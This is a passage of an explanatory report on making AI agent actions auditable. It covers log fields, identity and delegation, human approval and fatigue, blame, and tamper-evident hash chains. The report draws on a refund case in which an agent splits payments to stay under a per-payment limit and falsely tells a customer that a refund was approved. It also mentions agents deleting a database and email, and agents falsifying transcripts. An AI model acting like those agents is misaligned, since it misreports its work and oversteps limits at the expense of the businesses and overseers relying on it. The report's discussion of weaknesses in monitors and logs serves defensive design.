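Five may not be the right number. Nian and colleagues argue that other candidates either reduce to one of the five or, like privacy, are constraints on the design, but they acknowledge that they have no formal proof. Access seems to be missing. The hospital group that rents its screening agent could have no right to see the vendor's log, even if that log were complete, signed and checkable. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* covers this by requiring that the auditor can obtain the records.

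The paper's formal definition also requires a system to reach a minimum level on seven of the ten measures. Each company has to set its own minimums, and the paper gives no guidance on what is good enough.

### Why one missing field can make a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule requires a certain field, and that field is missing from every entry that could help decide the rule, the verdict is undecidable no matter how many events the log contains. They call this "not a deep result". It follows almost directly from their definitions, because they define a rule as decidable only when the record holds every field it requires.

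*ClaimReceipt* (2026) has a test that makes the reason clearer. Let τ be a complete history of what happened, φ(τ) the record it leaves, and c(τ) the true answer to the auditor's question. The recorded fields are sufficient if, for any two histories,

φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

The fields are sufficient only if any two histories that leave the same record also have the same answer, so a single counterexample proves them insufficient.

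The refund case has such a pair of histories. In one, the agent pays five refunds of $96 on a single order without approval. The total of $480 is over the $100 limit for one order, so the agent broke the rule. In the other, the customer returns five items from five separate orders, each worth $96, and the agent pays the refunds at the same times as before. No order goes over $100, so the agent complied. If the log records only times, amounts, cards and results, its entries are identical in both histories. Any method that uses only the log, however sophisticated, must give the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

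Five payments to one card within a few minutes are a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove a violation, because some customers return five items at once.

The proposition is sometimes stricter than necessary. Suppose the log contains a single refund of $150, with no order number, and a reliable note that nobody approved it. Whichever order the refund belongs to, that order is over the limit, so the agent broke the rule. Under Nian and colleagues' definition, the rule would still be undecidable. An auditor would do better to ask whether different histories that fit the entries could lead to different verdicts, and to answer "undecidable" only if they could.

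The record can also include more than one log. If the retailer's order system keeps the reference number of each payment, an investigator can use those numbers to match the payments to the order. But if no surviving system links the payments to the order, nobody can add that link afterwards.

Order numbers alone cannot show that the refund broke the rule, because the reviewer must also know that nobody approved it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that an auditor needs a complete record for the period to prove that something did not happen. An empty approval field could mean that nobody approved the refund or that the software never saves approvals. The retailer should therefore record "none requested" as a separate value. The table shows the entry for the second payment, which took the order over the limit, before and after these changes.

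| Field | Old entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | April 14, 15:12 | April 14, 15:12 |
| Trigger | | Customer's chat message 7741 |
| Input | | Fingerprint of the order details |
| Tool and amount | Refund, $96 | Refund, $96 |
| Card | Ending 4417 | Ending 4417 |
| Order number | | 58213 |
| Refunded on this order | | $96 before, $192 after |
| Rule applied | | Limit check, version 3: $100 per payment, allowed |
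| Approval | | None requested |
| Model and prompt | | Model 2.1, prompt 14 |
| Earlier attempts | | One refund of $96, paid |
| Result | Paid | Paid |

With the new entry, an investigator can see that the order had reached $192 without approval. The line for the rule shows why, since it gives the limit as $100 per payment instead of per order. An investigator could not have learned this from a log that recorded only the word "allowed".

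Auditors still have to decide how to treat a requirement when they cannot tell whether it was met. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) counts it as not met and attaches a marker for missing evidence. That is a sensible default when a company is deciding whether to trust an agent with more money. It would be an unfair basis for disciplining a shift lead, since the evidence may be missing for reasons unrelated to the shift lead's actions. The marker lets a reader distinguish missing evidence from a proven violation.

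### Three measures on a small log

Nian and colleagues define their measures by formulas, three of which the retailer can work out by hand:

- Action coverage is the number of relevant actions that appear in the record, divided by the number that took place. An action counts as covered if the record holds anything about it at all.
- Record fidelity is the share of needed fields that survive, averaged over the covered actions. The needed fields are the smallest set from which someone could reconstruct the action's outside effect.
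- The share of decidable rules is the number of rules on which the record permits a verdict, divided by the number of rules.

Suppose the agent took seven relevant actions that afternoon. It looked up the order, paid five refunds and sent one email. The old log contains the refunds and the email but not the lookup, so coverage is 6/7, or 86%.

A refund needs four fields (amount, card, order number and result), and the old log has three of them, or 75%. The email needs a recipient and its text, and the log has only the recipient, or 50%. Averaged over the five refunds and one email, fidelity is (5 × 0.75 + 0.5) / 6, or 71%.

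The retailer has four rules for the agent. No single payment may exceed $100, and the agent may not pay refunds between midnight and 6 a.m. Reviewers can check compliance with these two rules because the old log records amounts and times. The other two rules are that a shift lead must approve payments totaling more than $100 on one order, and that the agent must look up an order before refunding it. Reviewers can't check either of these from the old log, so it is sufficient for only 50% of the rules.

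The retailer then adds order numbers, approvals and lookups but still leaves out the text of emails.

| Measure | Old log | New log |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 6/7 = 86% | 7/7 = 100% |
| Record fidelity | 4.25/6 = 71% | 6.5/7 = 93% |
| Decidable rules | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |

The new figures look excellent, but the log still doesn't contain the false statement that someone had approved the refund. The share of decidable rules is 100% only because no rule on the list concerns that email. If the retailer adds a rule that the agent may mention an approval to a customer only when there is one, the share drops to 80% (4 of 5). This rule is also harder for software to check than the others, because someone has to interpret the email. Nian and colleagues limit their measures to rules that software can check from fields. The retailer could make its new rule checkable in this way by having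 the agent choose from fixed email templates and logging the template's number.

Fidelity can also rise when a log gets worse. If the old log had omitted the email entirely, fidelity would have increased from 71% to 75%, because the average covers only recorded actions. Coverage would have fallen to 5/7, so a company has to report both figures.

A more basic difficulty with coverage, outside an invented example, is knowing that seven actions took place. If that count comes from the log itself, coverage will always be 100%. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a proof that a record written only by the party under audit cannot show that nothing is missing. *ClaimReceipt* makes a similar point about its own records and calls for the expected set of events to be fixed before anyone sees the outcomes. The retailer can count refunds independently from its card processor's statement and emails from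 the mail server. It may have no outside source for the lookups.

### Which version acted and who released it

The new entry identifies the agent's instructions as prompt 14, but it does not show who wrote them, who approved them, or whether they were supposed to be in use on April 14. Those facts come from events days or months before the refund.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the same problem at an imaginary bank. Months after the bank launches a chatbot, a customer complains that it recommended an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt and settings the chatbot was using, which customers it was open to, and who had approved that. This information is often scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads.

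One proposal is to log events throughout the model's lifecycle. Software records some of these events, such as DeploymentCompleted when a version goes live, RolloutChanged when that version reaches a different group of users, and ServingConfigChanged when someone edits the prompt or settings. People write the other entries. An Approval authorizes a step, a RiskWaiver permits an exception to a normal control within stated limits, and an Attestation formally states something, such as that testing is complete. Each entry written by a person names who made the decision and gives the reasons and any conditions.

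The retailer's release log for the spring might look like this:

| Date | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Approval | Operations manager approves prompt 13 for a trial in one region |
| March 4 | DeploymentCompleted | Prompt 13 goes live in that region |
| March 20 | RiskWaiver | Head of payments suspends the weekly check of refunds until April 30 |
| April 2 | RolloutChanged | An engineer extends the agent to every region |
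| April 9 | ServingConfigChanged | The same engineer replaces prompt 13 with prompt 14 |

If the log contains every approval, nobody approved prompt 14 or the extension beyond the first region. The weekly check that might have caught the split refunds was suspended with permission. Even a perfect record of the refund itself would not show any of this.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies with high-risk systems could require an Approval before every DeploymentCompleted event. This requirement would have missed both unapproved changes at this retailer, because they were recorded as other event types. An agent's behavior can depend as much on its prompt as on its model, so the requirement should also cover changes to settings and the group of users.

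Neither log can replace the other. Nian and colleagues note that this release log covers a model's training and deployment but omits tool calls, retries and handovers between agents. Each action entry needs an identifier for the deployment that produced it, so that the two logs can be connected. Ojewale and colleagues include such a field in their format. They also built a small demonstration program that records software events and human decisions in one file, but they leave to later field studies how auditors and developers would use such records.

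They also caution that a sequence of events does not establish a cause. Prompt 14 went live five days before the agent split the refunds, so it is worth testing, but the agent might also have split them under prompt 13.

### How much agent software records

Yu looked for such records in ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework, by searching its 200 source files for code that deals with security, logging, approvals and similar matters. The search found no structured record of the agent's actions. The framework has a shared component for reporting events, but 68 files bypass it and write their own log messages. Code for human approval is spread over 17 files, only one of which belongs to the module built for approvals, so an engineer who wanted to log every approval would have to check all 17.

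This is fairly direct evidence about one framework. It comes from searching the code for typical terms, so it could have missed an unusual design. Yu also has some interest in finding the problem, because Yu proposes a method for fixing it.

Nian and colleagues report broader but less direct evidence from a scan of six open-source agent projects. The scan used Agent Audit, a program some of these researchers built to search code for security weaknesses. It produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it.

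They say that these are measurements of security, but argue that an unprotected system is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. If anyone can make a tool run arbitrary commands, those commands might also alter the log. But a project with unprotected tools could still keep an excellent log on a separate server, and a secure project could log nothing. The scan did not count missing order numbers, approvals or rule versions, so it doesn't show how many projects keep records that an auditor could use.

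The total of 617 findings warrants some caution even as a measure of security, since only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, it produced 680 raw findings, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 of them as probable false alarms. Five of the six projects accompany research papers from 2023 or 2024, so they may differ from what companies use now.

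### Whether blocking matters more than recording

For some actions, a company should clearly put its effort into prevention instead of documentation. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and a perfect record of those seconds would not have restored any data.

However, software can block only what its rules describe. The retailer's software blocked refunds above its limit but still allowed all five payments. Someone had to add up the payments by order afterwards to discover that the rule was wrong.

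*CatchBench* (2026) distinguishes the evidence available before, during and after an agent's run. Before the run, an inspector can read the code and settings but sees no actions. During it, a monitor has to decide based on what has happened so far. After it, an investigator can read everything that was kept. The first $96 refund was allowed by itself, and no monitor could have predicted that four more would follow. From the second refund onwards, a monitor with the order number and the running total could have blocked the rest. An auditor needs the same fields, so adding them to the payment software would have improved both the blocking and the record.

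Nian and colleagues make the same case with Aegis, their program that checks tool calls and writes a signed record of each decision. In their tests, it stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so one program can do both jobs without slowing an agent noticeably. The tests did not establish whether Aegis would stop attacks its developers had not thought of.

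Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would flag about 240 legitimate refunds among the retailer's 20,000 each month. The rate for refunds might well be different, because the test calls were things like database queries and file reads. The retailer would need a record of the flagged refunds to tell the mistakes from the real violations and correct the rule.

A company that cannot build both blocking and recording at once could start with blocking for deletions and large transfers, which are hard to undo. For small refunds it could start with recording, since it can usually recover the money or absorb the loss, and it can use the log to find where its rules are wrong.

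## Linking each action to a permission and a responsible person

The improved log entry in the refund case still doesn't show which account made the payment, or who had allowed the agent to use that account. Payment software usually fills in the account automatically from the login used for the request. If the engineers who set up the agent borrowed a shift lead's login, the ledger will list her as the person who paid all five refunds.

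### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

The shift lead has the authority to approve refunds above $100, so an auditor who checks the ledger for approvals will conclude that she made the unapproved refunds herself and had the authority to do so. She then has to prove that she was at lunch when they were issued.

A shared service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, makes it harder to tell who or what took an action. Suppose two contractors, the agent and a nightly script for canceled orders all use an account named "support-tools". The ledger correctly lists the account, but any of the four could have made the payment. If the retailer suspects the agent and disables the account, the script and the contractors lose access too.

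Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, explain why companies end up with these arrangements. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one program use a person's account with another, is designed for cases where the person is present to consent and a single program then acts. An agent may act hours after the person consents and call several services. Companies that apply the standard unchanged either let the agent reuse the person's token or give it a broad key that rarely changes. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% gave agents identities of their own. They did not conduct the survey themselves, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

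### An identity, an owner and a limited credential

The retailer should first give the agent its own account, such as "refund-agent". If many copies run at once, each copy also needs its own identifier. Otsuka and colleagues describe a standard called SPIFFE, under which an issuing service inspects a running program before giving it a short-lived certificate. The service can check which software the program was built from and which machine account it runs under, so a rogue program on the same computer can't get the agent's certificate just by requesting it.

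The certificate proves which program made a request, but not that the program is behaving as intended. The refund agent could receive the same certificate whether it was running prompt 13 or prompt 14.

The account also needs a named owner. In *The Missing Owner*, RH-ISAC, a group through which retail and hospitality companies share security information, describes a hypothetical agent that issues hundreds of refunds overnight. Each refund is too small to need a person's approval, but they go to the same few accounts. RH-ISAC suggests that the business unit that requested an agent should own it and answer for its scope and renewal, while the security team schedules reviews and can shut it off. At the retailer, the owner would be the operations manager, who approved the original trial. The register should list both the owner's job title and name, since people change jobs.

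Renewal is important because an agent can gain access that nobody decided to give it. If the engineer's unapproved changes in April had needed the owner's signature, the operations manager would at least have known about them.

An agent's credential, the data it presents to prove that it may act, should permit only what the task requires. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, gives a sample token for an email assistant. The token names the agent, the user who delegated the work and the purpose, and it expires after 24 hours. It lets the assistant read and draft email and view the calendar. If Yue's mail system had enforced a credential like this, the OpenClaw agent could not have deleted anything, even after losing her instruction.

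Limits like these can only be as specific as the software that enforces them allows. Many agents connect to their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Otsuka and colleagues point out that once an agent logs in to an MCP server, it can use every tool on it, with no separate check for each one. If the retailer put "issue refund" and "change customer's bank details" on one server, an agent meant only to issue refunds could also change bank details.

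### Signed delegation

A separate account shows that the agent acted, but not who gave it the authority. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a signed statement that a service can check before it carries out a request. At the retailer, the process would go like this:

1. The operations manager logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for users. The provider issues a token identifying the manager.
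2. The manager registers the refund agent with the provider, and the agent receives its own identifying token.
3. The manager signs a third token, the delegation. It refers to the other two, for example by their digital fingerprints, and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The payment service verifies the signature and both identities, then checks that the refund falls within the stated limits.

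This arrangement puts the manager and the agent in separate fields, so the ledger can record that refund-agent made a payment under the manager's authority, instead of attributing the payment to the manager.

Nian and colleagues note that the proposal covers the moment of authorization but not what the agent does afterwards. The retailer could prove that the manager authorized the agent on April 1 and still know nothing about five payments on April 14.

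A signed permission also preserves any mistake in it, such as a limit written per payment when the manager meant per order. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate a plain-English instruction into a formal rule for the user to review, but they acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors. They also warn that the outside service has to enforce the limits, and that the identity provider can see where each agent is used. Their paper describes a design but does not test it in a working company.

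### The refund case with one agent and with two

With these pieces in place, an investigator can trace each refund back from the ledger.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Refund tool to ledger | Five payments of $96, each with a request number |
| Agent to refund tool | Five requests from refund-agent, each citing chat message 7741 |
| Customer to agent | Message 7741, which asks for $480 |
| Operations manager to agent | Signed delegation: up to $100 per order, expires June 30 |

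The customer started the chain but could not authorize anything, so the investigator has to trace the permission back to the manager. The delegation covers only the first $96 payment.

Now suppose the retailer has a chat agent that talks to customers and passes their requests to a payments agent, which issues the refunds. The customer asks for $480, and five payments of $96 appear in the ledger under the payments agent's name. The chat agent may have requested $480 and the payments agent split it, or the chat agent may have requested five separate refunds. If the payments agent's log doesn't record the request and who sent it, the investigator can't tell which agent to fix. Nian and colleagues describe the same gap in a system where the log shows one agent's call to an outside service but not which agent started the task.

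A handover can also increase an agent's authority. Suppose the payments agent may refund up to $500 per order because shift leads use it too. The chat agent's limit is $100, but it can exceed that by asking the payments agent to issue the refund. To prevent this, each handover should pass on the sender's limits, which the receiving agent can narrow but never widen. The payments agent would then have to apply the $100 limit to the chat agent's requests and the $500 limit to a shift lead's.

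South and colleagues add a useful step in which the receiving agent replies with a structured interpretation of its permissions, and the user or the first agent approves it before work starts. If the payments agent had replied "five payments of $96 on order 58213", the log would show the split and who accepted it.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, no production-ready standard lets every service in such a chain verify the chain back to a person. The retailer can create its own format as long as it runs both agents. If a vendor runs the payments agent, the two companies may describe permissions differently. A service that receives "refunds: standard" from one and "tier 2" from the other cannot determine which permission is narrower.

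When the records linking an action to a permission and a responsible person are incomplete, investigators can sometimes recover part of the link. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent, but its accuracy fell to between 21% and 24% when the researchers removed all agent identifiers. The method works on written output, so it would help more with a disputed email than with a payment of $96.

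### What makes an approval good evidence

If a shift lead clicks "approve" at 15:12, the log should show what was on the screen, exactly which action it described, when the approval expired, and whether that was the action that ran.

A screen that said "Refund $96 to card ending 4417?" would be accurate but would leave out the earlier refunds on the order. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied this type of request, in which each step is allowed but the combination is forbidden. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file with an ordinary-looking name, then asks to send it to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

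They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The call, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
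| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary sentence may have helped further. Its adjusted advantage over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues had not registered the analysis in advance and call it exploratory. For the refund case, a sensible screen would show: "This payment would bring refunds on order 58213 to $192. The limit without approval is $100."

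Prompts in real use are often less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For instance, a user who approves running a setup script has approved whatever code is inside it.

Even when the approver is well informed, what happens next can differ from what they approved. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft, shows that a coding agent can run exactly the command a person approved and still have effects the person never saw, because the command sets off other programs. The payment software should compare the order, amount, card and agent with the approved request immediately before paying, and ask for approval again if any has changed. It should also reject expired approvals. Otherwise, an agent could use a shift lead's approval of one $96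 refund to issue four more that evening.

### Approving each refund, each shift or a rule

The retailer could ask a shift lead to approve each refund, the agent's work for a session, or a standing rule. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), the coding tools GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI Codex already offer a similar choice between one-time approval and approval that lasts for a session or longer.

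Our time estimate uses 33.2 seconds, from Hossain and colleagues' best screen, for a slow decision and about 8 seconds for a fast one. The faster figure comes from Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where people who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 of them. We assume that the retailer has 90 shifts a month and that 5% of refunds take an order over $100.

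| Approval | Decisions a month | Reviewers' time | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each refund | 20,000 | 44 to 184 hours | Reviewers may stop reading |
| Each shift | 90 | 12 to 50 minutes | One click covers about 220 refunds that nobody has seen |
| Standing rule, with approval above $100 per order | 1,000 | 2 to 9 hours | A mistake in the rule affects the other 19,000 |

The time for the standing rule leaves out the work of writing and testing it, which is where this retailer went wrong.

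If shift leads have to approve each refund, they will also refuse some legitimate ones, which the table doesn't show. With Hossain and colleagues' best screen, people refused 14% of legitimate requests. At that rate, the shift leads would turn down about 2,800 customers a month who were owed money. The real number would probably be much lower, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe and the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. But a company won't notice these mistakes if it counts only the bad refunds it stops.

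For this retailer, the standing rule is the best choice, as long as the software totals the refunds for each order. Approval by shift takes little effort because it hardly amounts to approving anything.

### Approval fatigue and over-trust

People who see the same prompt many times may start to approve it without reading. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in the coding agent Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company was also arguing for its own automated reviewer.

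A test with known dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that human testers in Anthropic's comparison stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer stopped 89%. The human testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with fatigue, but the testers missed about five in six commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. The blog also reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read some requests more carefully than others.

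The results of Yan's experiment are harder to explain by fatigue. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those that an automated reviewer referred to it. A third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

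The group with standing rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action and 46% in the group with the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had decided very little in advance. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan did not test that. Participants risked no real money, and the comparison is imperfect because people who chose "never" for a category did not see its prompts, and Yan later added some participants to the third group without random assignment.

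Tools that help people read a record can also make them overconfident. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) in which a new display helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also raised their false confidence. A retailer that adds a recommendation such as "looks routine" to each refund could have the same problem, so it would at least want to show the reviewer the order total that the recommendation was based on.

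Approval habits are a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns vendors against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a sign that users want the decision automated, since the clicks may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so experience doesn't simply make people careless.

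Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how extra approvals could make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer catches everything up to a set number of requests, *C*. After that, reliability after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C)).

When the reviewer had a capacity of 50 requests, the safest policy sent 72% of actions for review and let 22% of dangerous ones through. Sending every action for review let 39% of dangerous ones through. If one such reviewer had to approve all of the retailer's 670 or so daily refunds, the reviewer's reliability would fall to its floor of 20% at the ninetieth request and stay there for the other 580. Turan assumed this decline rather than measuring it in people, so the numbers illustrate the argument without proving it.

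The retailer can test its own reviewers instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to see whether people catch them. The retailer might insert ten fake requests a week that would take an order over its limit, with payment disabled. If the shift leads approve eight of them, their approvals of real refunds are weak evidence of careful review.

### Who gets the blame

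Suppose the retailer responds to the $480 loss by requiring shift leads to approve every refund. Six months later, one of them approves a split refund near the end of a day with 300 prompts. She did not choose the agent, write its limit or decide how many requests she would receive, but a reviewer could easily hold her responsible because the log contains her name and the exact time.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human in an automated system can take the blame for something she had little control over, while the system and its designers escape scrutiny. Better records can make this worse if they capture her click in detail but not the decisions that left her with 300 prompts.

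A company can assign authority and responsibility together before anything goes wrong. RH-ISAC's division of duties does some of this by making the business unit responsible for the agent's scope and giving the security team the power to stop the agent. At the retailer, the operations manager would be responsible for what the agent may do, and the payments team for whether the software applies the limit correctly.

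This reply works only if the owner has real authority. If an operations manager is named as owner but can't delay a launch or pay for a fix, the naming only shifts blame to someone more senior. RH-ISAC admits that naming an owner doesn't close the whole gap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends choosing reviewers who have the expertise to judge the agent's work and who don't benefit when it is approved. A shift lead who gets a bonus for clearing the refund queue quickly would fail the second condition.

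It is fair to hold a shift lead responsible for an approval if she could see the total for the order, had time to read it, and could refuse without being penalized for slowness. If the retailer gave her 300 requests a day and a target of eight seconds each, the person who set the target should be held responsible for what she missed.

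## Keeping the record complete, unaltered and lawful to hold

The retailer can assign blame fairly only if nobody has altered the log. But the shift lead might want to remove an approval, and the engineer who released prompt 14 without permission might want to add one. The agent could also damage the log if it has access.

### Keeping the agent away from its own log

Telling the agent to write a line after each action is the easiest way to build a log, but the refund agent's email about the approval showed that it doesn't report its own work reliably. An agent that can write to a file can usually overwrite it too, and might do so by accident, for example by deleting old logs when someone asks it to free up disk space. Investigators of an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 found that agents had falsified some transcripts.

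Separate software should therefore write the record. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and runs on a computer for which the agent has no password or key. The gateway checks each tool call against the rules, logs its decision, and only then answers "allow" or "deny". An agent that requests a refund, for example, cannot edit the log entry about it.

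This arrangement protects the log from the agent but not from the people who run the gateway. Kodathala acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the gateway's computer defeats the design.

### Append-only storage and the hash chain

Append-only storage accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions. This prevents accidental damage to the log and stops ordinary users from tampering with it. An administrator might still be able to turn off the restriction, edit an entry and turn the restriction back on, and the log would look normal afterwards.

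A hash chain makes that edit visible. Each record includes the digital fingerprint, or hash, of the record before it. Most of the systems in this section use the standard method SHA-256, which produces fingerprints 64 characters long. A simplified four-digit version, which can be worked out by hand, multiplies the previous record's fingerprint by 7, adds the order number and the amount, and keeps the last four digits. The first record has no predecessor, so its calculation uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

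These are the first three refunds on order 58213:

| Record | Order | Amount | Previous fingerprint, stored in the record | Calculation | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58213 | $96 | 0000 | 0 + 58,213 + 96 = 58,309 | 8309 |
| 2 | 58213 | $96 | 8309 | 58,163 + 58,213 + 96 = 116,472 | 6472 |
| 3 | 58213 | $96 | 6472 | 45,304 + 58,213 + 96 = 103,613 | 3613 |

Suppose the engineer changes the order number in record 2 to 61377, so that the payment seems to belong to a different order. A checking program repeats the calculations from record 1. Record 1 still gives 8309, which matches the number stored in record 2. Record 2 now gives 58,163 + 61,377 + 96 = 119,636, whose last four digits are 9636, but record 3 still contains 6472. The program reports a break between records 2 and 3. It cannot recover the original order number, so the retailer would need a backup.

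In the toy version, someone can easily alter a record without changing its fingerprint by adding 1 to the order number and subtracting $1 from the amount. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

The end of the chain is weaker because no later record holds a fingerprint of record 3. The engineer could delete that record and leave a valid chain of two. In a short test reported in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the checker caught every change to an entry's agent, model, time, tool or arguments, but it missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

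### Signatures and an outside copy

An engineer who controls the whole store can also repair the break. After changing record 2, the engineer replaces the 6472 in record 3 with 9636. Record 3 then gives 67,452 + 58,213 + 96 = 125,761, or 5761. Every link matches again, and a short script could do the same for a month of records.

A digital signature makes this harder. The logging program signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The engineer can still recalculate the fingerprints but cannot sign the new records without the private key. If that key is on the same server as the log, the signature adds little protection, so another team or a separate device should hold it.

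The program also has to sign the records as it writes them. Nian and colleagues note that signing an old log cannot show whether it was altered before then. If the retailer starts signing in May, signatures on the April records can reveal only changes made after they were signed.

The last step is to give an outside party a copy of the latest fingerprint. After record 3, the retailer sends its auditor the fingerprint, 3613, and the record count, three. The auditor learns nothing about the customer from these numbers but can later compare them with the log.

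| State of the log | Stored in record 3 for record 2 | Calculated from record 2 | Latest fingerprint | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6472 | 6472 | 3613 | Valid, and matches the auditor's copy |
| Record 2 changed | 6472 | 9636 | 3613 | Break between records 2 and 3 |
| Whole chain rebuilt | 9636 | 9636 | 5761 | Valid, but the auditor has 3613 |

The outside copy also exposes a deletion from the end, because the auditor would find two records instead of three.

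Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Their scale has no separate level for an outside copy. This is a gap because a company that holds its own signing key can rebuild the chain and sign it again, and the log would still rank at the highest level.

Outside copies protect only the records made before the latest copy. If the retailer sends a copy every midnight, the engineer has until midnight to rewrite that day's records. The copies also preserve false entries along with true ones, so someone who takes over the logging program can add invented approvals and the chain will still be valid.

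The outside party can be an auditor, a commercial timestamping service or a public blockchain, which is a shared ledger that no single company controls. *Agent Flight Recorder* estimates, from 100 test transactions and assumed fees, that publishing one fingerprint per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. If the retailer logs 200,000 events a month, it would publish a fingerprint every 22 minutes on average and pay about $4.60 a month on the low-cost blockchain.

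The same paper recommends a blockchain mainly for disputes between companies that have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. The retailer already has an auditor, so emailing the auditor the latest fingerprint each day would probably be enough. Whichever it chooses, it still needs the ordinary log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also proposes blockchain copies, but as an addition to conventional logging.

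### Tests of tampering and speed

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested these layers separately. The tests used artificial logs of 10,000 events, with entries edited, deleted or reordered at ten positions, including the last two. They also covered forks, in which someone keeps two versions of the log that share a beginning and shows each to a different person.

| Type of tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain with batch fingerprints | Chain, batches and outside copy |
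|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forked log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed one edit in ten and one deletion in ten, both at the last event. Adding a fingerprint for each batch of 100 events caught both in the test, but someone who controls the store could replace that fingerprint too. Only the outside copy revealed the forks, because both versions were valid chains. There were no false alarms.

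These percentages mostly confirm that the mathematics works as expected. The researchers chose the attacks themselves and ran each one once, so the results give little evidence about a skilled intruder who looks for weaknesses in the program or steals a key.

The experimenters also planted incidents in the logs and tried to investigate them. A text search for policy checks in the plain log returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant. A search by field in the structured log returned only the relevant entry. The experimenters wrote the queries knowing what they had planted, so a real investigator would probably find the search harder.

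The protection layers added little delay. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) with every layer on, compared with 20 for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the program was also preparing an outside copy. It could do this in the background. On 38 real events from a coding agent, the layers added about 14 microseconds per event.

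Papers on other systems report similarly small delays. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds for one entry in a hash chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports 174 microseconds for all its checks on a request with one tool call, measured on a single laptop without heavy load. The figures come from different machines and cover different work, so they don't show which design is fastest.

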